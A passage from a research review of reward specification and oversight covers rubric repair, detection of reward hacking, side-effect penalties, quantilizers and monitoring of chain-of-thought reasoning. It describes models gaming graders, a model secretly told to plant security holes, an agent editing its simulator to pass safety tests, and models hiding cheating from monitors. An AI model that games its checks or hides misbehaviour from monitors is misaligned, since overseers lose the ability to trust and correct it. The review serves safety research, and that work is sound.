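*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which several AI agents try to find and fix missing or inexact criteria in a rubric before training begins. One agent writes an answer designed to get full marks despite a serious fault. If the grader gives it full marks, a second agent checks that the fault is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. A third agent then revises the rubric. The grader marks the bad answer again to check that it now loses credit, and a fourth agent checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

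In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric has a criterion that catches this error.

To measure rubric quality, the researchers used pairs of answers in which the better one was already known, and counted how often each rubric scored it higher. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt were right 70.1% of the time. The best earlier method without a specially trained rubric writer reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists.

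Accuracy depended on the attacker writing out bad answers. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, probably because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers, and 72.8% when the attacker wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though often by a small margin. In a comparison that adjusts for answer length, it raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. The most capable model's win rate reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the best competing method. RubricArmor's advantage held under controls for length and formatting, two common ways to exploit a grader. Yang and colleagues call this indirect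 evidence that their method reduces reward hacking, since they did not look for hacking during training.

RubricArmor bears on the open question of whether critics can find objectives that nobody listed. It shows that AI agents can discover some missing criteria when the fault is visible in the answer and another model can confirm it. But in the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so a fault it doesn't recognise would probably remain after every round.

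### Finding when the hacking starts

However carefully developers prepare a rubric, they still need to notice when training begins to exploit it. This is hard to study in ordinary runs because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or all the biases of the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they plant a known bias. The reward is

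$$R=R_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The researchers can see both parts of the reward separately. They date the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus has grown noticeably and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

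They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench, with one bias at a time. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Hacking began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, because ordinary training was already reinforcing it. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took over 450 steps to emerge in both tasks.

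The damage was substantial despite the late start. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could date the start of hacking from the training records alone. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, looked for a feature that had spread, and narrowed down when it began to spread. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the hacking emerged so gradually that the researchers could only date its start to within a 142-step range. Two simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning one step at a time, missed the hacking in three runs.

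Comparing answers over time therefore seems more useful than reading them one by one. But every run in this test contained a single planted bias that the model exploited, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms when the model exploits nothing, or how well it would work with a real grader that has many overlapping biases. CHERRL's agent also only reports the problem, so someone still has to change the grader or the rubric.

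### Checking the graders as the model improves

Developers who suspect a grader is unreliable may test it on the model's latest answers and retrain it if it does badly. This test can mislead when it compares a checker for one criterion with the overall success of the answer. Cieślak and Łubiński show that a sound format checker can appear to fail this comparison as the model improves. They also derive when the test misleads and explain how to correct it.

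Their measure is the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already meet the checker's own criterion and fail for some other reason. The overall score is then

$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the checker separates successes from answers that fail its criterion, and $A_{\text{other}}$ how well it separates them from answers that fail for other reasons. A perfect checker of one criterion has $A_{\text{own}}=1$. It can't distinguish among answers that all meet the criterion, so $A_{\text{other}}=0.5$, and its overall score is $1-q/2$.

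In the mathematics experiment, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96 because the trained model nearly always used the right format. Even a perfect format checker's score would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52. When $q$ is large, the score may give no information about how well the checker does its intended task. For example, if $q$ is 0.7, an overall score of 0.6 is compatible with any value of $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1.

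The test can also give the worse of two checkers the higher score. In an engine-design task, a learned feasibility checker made some mistakes, but its scores also contained a little information about whether designs met the other requirement. It scored 0.532 overall, while a perfect feasibility checker scored 0.515.

Acting on the result can then damage a working checker. In the heart-recording experiment, the checker tested whether a proposed signal-processing program was valid and would run within time and memory limits. It scored perfectly at first. Retraining it to predict overall success on the newest outputs lowered that score to about 0.9 in the neural-network versions and to between 0.52 and 0.57 in the decision-tree versions.

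Using the correct labels for the checker's own criterion mostly prevented this, but in one of the four settings the score still fell to 0.77. The improved model rarely broke the limits, so the new data contained too few examples of the violations the checker was supposed to catch. When the researchers added an equal number of outputs from before training, the score stayed at 1.00 in every setting.

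For a rubric, this means keeping examples of answers that fail each criterion, even after the model stops producing them. If a medical assistant now nearly always warns against stopping the tablets, its developer would keep early replies without the warning, in case a later version drops it. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel avoids the misleading comparison because it marks each criterion directly. Cieślak and Łubiński's evidence on retraining comes from small checkers, including a simple word-based classifier for text. They have not tried the repair on a grader the size of a language model.

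## Limiting the damage when the reward stays incomplete

Even with good rubrics and graders, a designer may have no signal for the patient's health six months later. The designer can still restrict how the system pursues the rest of the reward. Every such restriction makes the system somewhat less useful, and most depend on someone noticing harm when it happens.

### Holding the other attributes fixed

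Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems predict that omitted attributes fall to their floors, also look for remedies within the same model. In the simplest one, the robot may not change any attribute that the reward omits. The designers take people's true utility as the reward, but enter the omitted attributes at their starting values:

$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J})=U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\,s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}\big),$$

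where $\mathcal J$ is the set of rewarded attributes and $\mathcal K$ the set of omitted ones. While the omitted attributes stay where they were, reward and utility are the same number, so any gain in reward is an equal gain for people. This is their Proposition 2.

The recommendation system shows the drawback of this restriction. It started with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, which used up the whole budget. If diversity and well-being must stay fixed, the squares of the other two can add up to at most 8, and their sum is already highest at 2 each. Utility stays at 17.6, although 20 is possible, because the restriction that prevents the harm also prevents trading some diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement.

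It is also hard to build because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and nobody has a list of them. If designers could list and measure them all, they could have included them in the reward.

### Changing the reward as the world changes

People can also step in while the robot works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new reward or switches it off.

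Without further assumptions, checking the robot at intervals guarantees no benefit. A robot could raise a rewarded attribute by 0.01 while lowering an omitted one by 100, and its reward would still go up. However short the interval, some such robot would do net harm before the person's next check. By Proposition 3, the best guaranteed result is therefore zero gain, which the person gets by switching the robot off immediately.

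To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one. They show in Theorem 3 that the person should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, which are those that yield the most utility per unit of the constraint used up. Near that state, every efficient change that raises the reward also raises true utility, because it moves resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. The theorem assumes smooth functions, with utility concave and the constraint convex.

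The guarantee holds only in a neighbourhood of the current state, since sensitivities change as resources move. Proposition 4 therefore adds a limit on how fast the robot can change the state. If the robot can't leave the neighbourhood before the next update, a person who keeps choosing the most sensitive attributes gets an improvement at every interval.

This can stop too early. Suppose the reward can include only two attributes, and the recommendation system starts with three attributes at 2 and the fourth at 9.4 (invented values that fit the constraint). The first three are tied for the highest sensitivity, so any reward with two terms leaves out at least one that matters just as much. The robot could then raise the rewarded attributes by lowering an omitted one, and Theorem 3 no longer applies.

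Combining the two remedies solves this. In Proposition 5, the person rewards only two attributes, the most sensitive and the least sensitive, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

| Update | Attributes afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 2, 9.4 | 15.4 |
| Reward the first and fourth | 6.8, 2, 2, 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Reward the second and fourth | 6.8, 5, 2, 5 | 18.8 |
| Reward the first and third | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |

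Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best possible outcome. It also works without the speed limit, because the reward equals true utility while the other attributes stay fixed.

All of these updates require a person who sees the whole state and knows which attributes matter most in it. If diversity and well-being are at 6.8, as in the original start, and nobody can observe them afterwards, a person who assumes they haven't changed will keep rewarding revenue and engagement until those also reach 6.8, because only then do all four look equally sensitive. By that point diversity and well-being have fallen to 2 and utility is back at 17.6, so the person has gained nothing, even though they updated the reward correctly given what they knew. For the medical assistant, someone would have to notice that patients' later health had become the most pressing objective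 before any patient got worse.

### Penalties for side effects

Practical versions of the first remedy penalise change in general instead of listing what must stay fixed. In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein suggested subtracting a large penalty for the difference between the world as it is and as it would have been if the AI system had never existed. Later methods measure what the system makes possible or impossible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on one of these, attainable utility preservation, which Turner and co-authors introduced in 2020.

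The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be things people care about, and a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the system could still achieve that goal if it took action $a$ now. The system then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for crossing a room by a direct route that breaks a vase, or 9 for going round it (all these numbers are invented). Its two auxiliary goals are moving the vase to a shelf and reaching the window. If the robot waits, the values it could still achieve on these goals are 8 and 6. After the direct route they are 0 and 5, and after the detour 8 and 5. The penalties before weighting are 9/14 for the direct route and 1/14 for the detour, so if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above 1.75, the robot goes round the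 vase without anyone having told it that vases matter. If $\lambda$ is above 126, though, even the penalty for the detour exceeds its reward, and the robot doesn't move.

The penalty also counts increases in ability, which discourages the system from acquiring capabilities it doesn't need for the task. The method assumes that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably has a large effect on the things people care about, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Overman and Bayati add that the original method has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and requires working out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal.

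A harmless baseline can be hard to find, too. If the medical assistant's baseline is to give no answer, the man with swollen ankles may stop his tablets on his own.

### Adjusting the penalty after each harm

Overman and Bayati address the choice of $\lambda$. Their method, calibrated collective oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as small AI models that each look at one aspect of an action. The penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the baseline. The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own estimate of how good the action is. After each action, someone observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm updates the penalty weight:

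$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. The weight stays level on average when one action in twenty is harmful, which matches the 5% target.

The guarantee follows from a limit on how high the weight can go. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always takes the baseline action. The method assumes that this action is safe, so the weight then falls. It can never rise above $\bar\lambda+\eta$, and since every harm pushes it up, the number of harms is limited as well:

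$$\text{average loss after } t+1 \text{ actions}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}.$$

If the numerator is 10, the excess over the target is at most 10 percentage points after 100 actions and 1 point after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and no matter how poor the overseers are, as long as their scores distinguish every other action at least slightly from the baseline. But poor overseers make the agent less useful. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, the weight has to rise until the agent rarely does anything but the baseline action.

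In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, using a different amount of effort for each patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline. For the most thorough patch, the model was secretly instructed to insert a security hole half the time, on average. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch ten times, seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of issues solved by choosing at random between the baseline and the most thorough patch, in whatever proportion gives the same rate of security holes.

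| Target | Patches with a planted hole | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than random choice at the same level of risk, so the overseers seem to have contributed little beyond the automatic adjustment. The form of the penalty may be part of the reason, since it penalises a patch that looks better than the baseline as much as one that looks worse. Random choice does require knowing the rate of sabotage beforehand, whereas the algorithm finds the right level on its own. When Overman and Bayati raised the rate of sabotage from 20% to 80% midway,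 their method stayed within about 2 points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote among overseers went far above it.

Restraint reduced performance less in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps, and the agent's average game score was about the same as without oversight (55.5 compared with 54.0). With a 5% target, violations fell to 6.2% of steps, but the average score dropped to 39.5. An AI model judged which actions were violations, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.

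The guarantee, like the reward updates, depends on people noticing harm. The algorithm treats an undetected harm as a safe action and becomes less cautious. If people notice half the harms, holding the observed rate at 5% permits a true rate of 10%. If they notice none, the weight keeps falling until it no longer constrains the agent.

Late feedback is better than none, but it weakens the bound. If each loss is observed up to $D$ actions late, the bound grows by $D/(t+1)$. For a harm that takes six months to appear, that term is roughly six months divided by the time the system has been running, regardless of the number of users, so it would take fifty years to fall to one percentage point. This is a worst case, and the true rate could settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

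A long-run average is also the wrong target for rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. A system that meets a 1% target for harmful replies may still give 10,000 of them in a million replies.

### Choosing at random from a trusted distribution

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limits harm without anyone having to observe it. It starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the replies that competent clinicians would write. It ranks the actions by reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ (the top 1% when $q=0.01$), and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often it occurs under $\gamma$.

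Discarding 99% of the distribution makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before, and no action can become more likely than that. So for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(a)].$$

The expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one in 100,000 clinicians' replies would lead a patient to stop his treatment, at most one in 1,000 quantilized replies will. The bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, because the procedure doesn't use any measure of harm.

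Cross and colleagues recommend such designs because even a very accurate reward may be unsafe to maximise. They consider worlds described by a fixed number of continuous quantities, and a training process that guarantees the reward agrees with people's values to within any chosen tolerance on nearly all states. However strict the guarantee, some reward that meets it has a narrow spike at the state people like least, and that spike is its maximum. A system that maximises this reward would choose that state. If the actions that lead to the spike have a total probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks one of them with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

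Their example of trains at a junction shows when this fails. Two trains approach two switches and crash if both turn. A faulty reward gives the crash the highest score but has the right values for the other three settings. If the trusted distribution makes all four settings equally likely and $q$ is one half, the quantilizer chooses at random between the crash and the best setting. It therefore crashes half the time, which is twice the trusted distribution's 25% and the most the bound allows. The choices of experienced signallers, who would turn both trains once in 100,000 cases, would make a much better trusted distribution.

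A quantilizer also inherits the faults of the people whose behavior it samples from. If 5% of clinicians' replies suggest antibiotics too readily, a bound of a hundred times that rate is above 100%, so it doesn't limit how often the quantilizer makes the same mistake.

The restriction makes the system less useful because it can't do better than the best of what the trusted distribution contains. A smaller $q$ gives higher rewards but a weaker bound, and long tasks weaken the bound further. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with $q=0.01$, a disastrous sequence can become $100^{10}$ times as likely. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to sample and rank whole plans, but people would rarely produce a good plan for a task they don't know how to do.

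### Staying close to a reference model

The penalty in ordinary RLHF for drifting from the starting model is a looser form of the same idea. If training reached the exact optimum, the policy would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with most rubrics, the factor is at most $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at about 0.22 that is 100, the same protection as a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. A learned reward model usually has no maximum score, so there is no fixed limit on the factor.

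The penalty delays over-optimisation, but it can still happen. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in GPT-3-generation language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. In 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with a weak rubric grader.

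In 2024, Kwa and co-authors found that whether the penalty fails even at its optimum depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million under the reference model to 1%, the penalty increases very little, because it is an average over all answers. The table compares two invented reward models. In the light-tailed one, the highest wrong score grows slowly as answers get rarer. In the heavy-tailed one, it grows by a factor of a thousand each time the answer becomes a million times rarer.

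| How often the reference model writes the answer | Probability after training | Divergence from the reference | Reward gained, light tail | Reward gained, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in $10^{6}$ | 1% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Once in $10^{12}$ | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that exploits rarer errors can gain more reward with less divergence from the reference model, without limit. The best policy under the divergence penalty can then get an enormous reward while being no more useful to people than the reference model. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, relaxing the penalty makes the policy better. The reward models that Kwa and co-authors tested looked light-tailed, so this failure is more a risk for future rewards than an explanation of problems with past ones.

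"Catastrophic" here means that training brings no improvement, which is milder than the word suggests. In the second row of the table, 99.9% of the answers are the ones the reference model would have given. The harm from the other 0.1% depends on their content, which the divergence doesn't measure.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask whether designers could avoid these restraints by specifying the reward well enough. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold. This threshold lies between the result of an agent acting without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes, which is mostly harmless, and the result of a highly capable agent maximising an arbitrary reward.

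Their theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's wishes that a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{bits required}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{threshold}\,\big\|\,\text{arbitrary reward}\big).$$

The divergence compares two coin flips, one whose chance of success equals the threshold value and one whose chance of success is about the same as the chance that an arbitrary reward produces something good. It grows as good outcomes get rarer. The number $p$ is the agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. If $p$ is small, most of the good outcomes a designer describes will be impossible, so the reward has to describe a great many of them.

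With a threshold of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.001 for arbitrary rewards, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make 4 billion comparisons. (The inputs are invented. Marklund and colleagues suggest that $1/p$ may be in the millions or billions for a coding agent.)

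The theorem assumes that the reward scores only outcomes, that the designers fix it before the agent learns about the world, and that the agent maximises it perfectly. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, with $p$ now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance stays tiny if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together. Whether the theorem is alarming depends mostly on this assumption, because if the groups were broad enough to be reachable one time in a hundred, the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to 400, which is no obstacle.

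Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when protective equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to foresee them all.

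They recommend restraining the agent with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, whose behaviour is harmless but uninformed. They prove that with any amount of information about people's wishes, however small, some combination of reward and penalty strength gives a better result than doing nothing useful. The proof doesn't give a way to find the right strength, and a restrained agent gives up much of the value that a more capable one could have produced. They therefore also suggest revising the reward while the agent works, by giving it feedback on what it does and having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover a reward that changes, so it doesn't show whether updating would be enough.

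### Checks kept out of the reward

Developers need evidence undistorted by training to update a reward, adjust a penalty or decide when to stop. One way to protect it is to leave some checks out of the reward.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs of cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 90 of those 100. If a grader lowers the reward for each mention, the model can get more reward either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. If the model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs after training and mentions it in 5, the flags have fallen by 94% but the cheating by only half. If the developer had penalised cheating through its visible effects and kept the reasoning out of the reward, the flags would have stayed a better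 guide to how often the model cheats.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that OpenAI's guidelines hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A separate live monitor looks for misaligned actions and can pause the run.

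Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from graders takes care. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which graders had access to the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during training. OpenAI examined whether this had made the models harder to monitor and became less worried about those incidents, though it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company was testing how reliably monitors could detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour during training and before release.

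Protecting a check means that a developer can't use a good detector to train away what it detects. When the check raises an alarm, they can stop the run, repair the task that rewarded cheating, or start again. Even these responses select somewhat for models that evade the check. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the fewest flags may pick one that hides its cheating well. But choosing the best of ten can make releasing any kind of model at most ten times as likely as it would be with a single run, by the same reasoning as for a quantilizer. If one training run in 1,000 would produce a model that conceals its cheating, the chance of releasing such a model is at most one in 100. Putting the check into the reward removes that limit, because training then pushes towards concealment at every step.

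## Whether specifying objectives and overseeing AI are one research problem

A penalty for side effects works only if somebody has decided what counts as harm and somebody notices when it happens. Researchers usually call the first job specification, which means choosing what a system should do and expressing it in a form that training can use. The second job is oversight. Whether they are one research problem or two depends largely on how evaluators judge the outcomes they see. If evaluators consider everything they care about, showing them more of each outcome also brings more objectives into the reward. But if they only answer questions that someone else has set, choosing those questions is a separate job.

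### When evaluators supply the objectives

Leike and colleagues want the user's feedback to determine the whole reward. They hope an accurate enough reward model would remove every incentive the user didn't intend, including incentives to cause side effects or cheat when no supervisor is present. They call reward modeling a "one-stop solution" for this class of problems.

Their argument that such a reward exists is short. Let $H$ be the set of complete histories of behaviour that the user would accept, and define

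$$r(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h\in H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If some policy can keep every history inside $H$, then any policy that maximises this reward also does so, without anyone having to list objectives. For the medical assistant, a history in which the man gets scared and stops taking his tablets falls outside $H$, even if no one wrote down "the patient should stay on his treatment".

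The argument doesn't show that anyone can learn this reward. Learning it would take a judge who recognises every unacceptable history, and a reward model that generalises correctly from a limited number of the judge's verdicts. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.

Amodei and colleagues, including Paul Christiano, also define an objective through a judgement. Their cleaning robot's goal is to please a user who inspects the result at length. This goal covers anything that would bother that user, whether or not the designers thought of it. Amodei and colleagues add that even occasional detailed inspections could encourage the robot to be open. If it hides a mess under the rug, the user's first reaction becomes a worse guide to the final verdict, so the robot loses an easily obtained source of information about its true reward.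 Christiano's later work on debate and on eliciting latent knowledge tries to bring evaluators closer to being as well informed as this user.

Developers need a list of objectives again, however, once the evaluation is too large for one person. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. The user has no time to read each draft, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, and report on the characters and the prose. Leike and colleagues point out that this division must cover every aspect of the novel, because if nobody assesses an aspect, training may push it in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one AI system propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. Alternatively, developers could judge the division by its results in the real world.

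The view that specifying objectives and overseeing AI are one research problem therefore also includes a search for missing objectives. Leike and colleagues assign this search to the oversight system, and their case for treating the two as one problem depends on whether such a system can do the search.

### When someone has to write the objectives down

Skalse, who led the work on unhackable rewards, begins *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) by asking which language people should use to give goals to AI systems. The usual choice is a single reward for each step, with later rewards counting for less. Alternatives include several separate rewards, rewards that depend on the whole history, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always keep the door shut until the alarm stops". Skalse would compare these languages by what they can express and how easily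 people can use them. Even an evaluator who sees everything can't communicate a preference that the chosen language can't express, as the dispute over single-number rewards showed.

He also asks how to measure the distance between two specifications. Suppose the right reward $R$ gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones. The reward $1{,}000R$ differs from it by 999 on every good answer but ranks all policies in the same order. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ never differ by more than 0.002, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. A developer who judges a learned reward by its average numerical error could therefore reject one that ranks policies correctly or accept one that ranks them in reverse.

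This part of the agenda is also useful for oversight, because developers could use it to work out how accurate evaluators have to be. Skalse then asks whether RLHF would learn a good reward if it ran forever, and how badly a learning method fails when its assumptions about people are slightly wrong. He lists Lang and Forré's paper on evaluators' beliefs, which has "scalable oversight" in its title, among the work that contributes to his aims. His agenda develops separate mathematics for specification, but it does not claim that oversight is irrelevant to specification.

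Vamplew and colleagues treat the structure of the objectives as a choice for designers, who decide how many separate scores to keep, what each one stands for, and whether to fix the balance before training or leave it adjustable. Vamplew and colleagues also describe an agent, built by Harland and co-authors in 2023, that learned a range of policies with different compromises between objectives. The agent observed a person's reaction after each action. If the person seemed displeased, it apologised, updated its estimate of what they wanted, and switched to another policy.

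An agent of this kind can correct a trade-off error while it works, but its policies differ only in how they balance the scored objectives. If the person dislikes something that none of the scores measure, switching policies will help only by luck. The designers' initial choice of what to score therefore limits what later feedback can fix.

### Whose objectives count

The cleaning example has one well-informed user, but many AI systems affect people who want different things. Research on pluralistic alignment studies how a system should respond to these differences. Vamplew and colleagues discuss three aims: a system may weigh several values, let each user adjust the balance between them, or take account of everyone its decisions affect. The last aim requires objectives that cover everything any affected person considers relevant, and a policy that reflects all of their interests.

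Agreeing on the facts doesn't always settle which policy to choose. Suppose perfect oversight has shown how well two policies for advising on antibiotics would serve three groups, scored from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented).

| Policy | Patients with mild infections | Their carers | People who later catch a resistant infection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest antibiotics readily | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |
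| Suggest antibiotics sparingly | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |

The plain average favours suggesting antibiotics readily. Vamplew and colleagues also apply the sorted sum to people instead of objectives, which gives the most weight to whichever group does worst. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first policy scores 4.7 and the second 5.2, so this rule favours the second. More information about the outcomes wouldn't settle which rule to use, because both rules use the same six numbers.

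Leike and colleagues consider one system that serves one user, so the strongest reason for calling specification a separate problem is outside the scope of their paper.

Developers can collect some of the information that such choices need. In the PRISM project, a diverse group of people rated AI models' replies on qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and also reported how much each quality mattered to them. People can give this second kind of feedback, which concerns the weights, without judging any particular reply. Vamplew and colleagues consider PRISM a major step, but note that its conversations are all in English and its participants are online workers.

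Better data would not settle who gets to choose the rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns of "pluralism washing", in which technical work on diverse values distracts from who holds power over AI.

### How surveys and official documents divide the field

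Several overviews of AI safety research list specifying objectives and overseeing AI separately, but they divide the work differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "specification" for defining the desired behaviour, "validation" for checking that this definition meets people's needs, and "verification" for checking that the finished system meets the definition. The document came out of an April 2025 conference that brought together over 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

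Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by which of 13 problems they could address. One of these problems is about specifying values, and another is about deceiving supervisors. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) instead divides the field by what researchers mean by "alignment".

| Source | Choosing and expressing objectives | Checking outcomes |
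|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | A wrong objective, leading to side effects or reward hacking | A right objective that costs too much to evaluate often |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Specification and validation, including automated stand-ins for human judgement | Scalable oversight, under the control of highly capable systems |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | "Value is fragile and hard to specify" (24 agendas) | "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors" (26 agendas) |
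| Jha and colleagues | No separate category | No separate category |

These headings are weak evidence about whether the two are one research problem, since a survey may use separate headings only because different people do the work. The Shallow Review's counts don't show how many agendas address both problems. The 2025 Singapore Consensus puts scalable oversight under control, but it treats turning human oversight into automated systems as a main challenge of specification and notes that the two areas intersect. Some lists of research topics put RLHF under specification and recursive reward modeling under oversight, although recursive reward modeling is RLHF with assisted evaluators. Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, describe reward modeling itself as a technique for scalable oversight.

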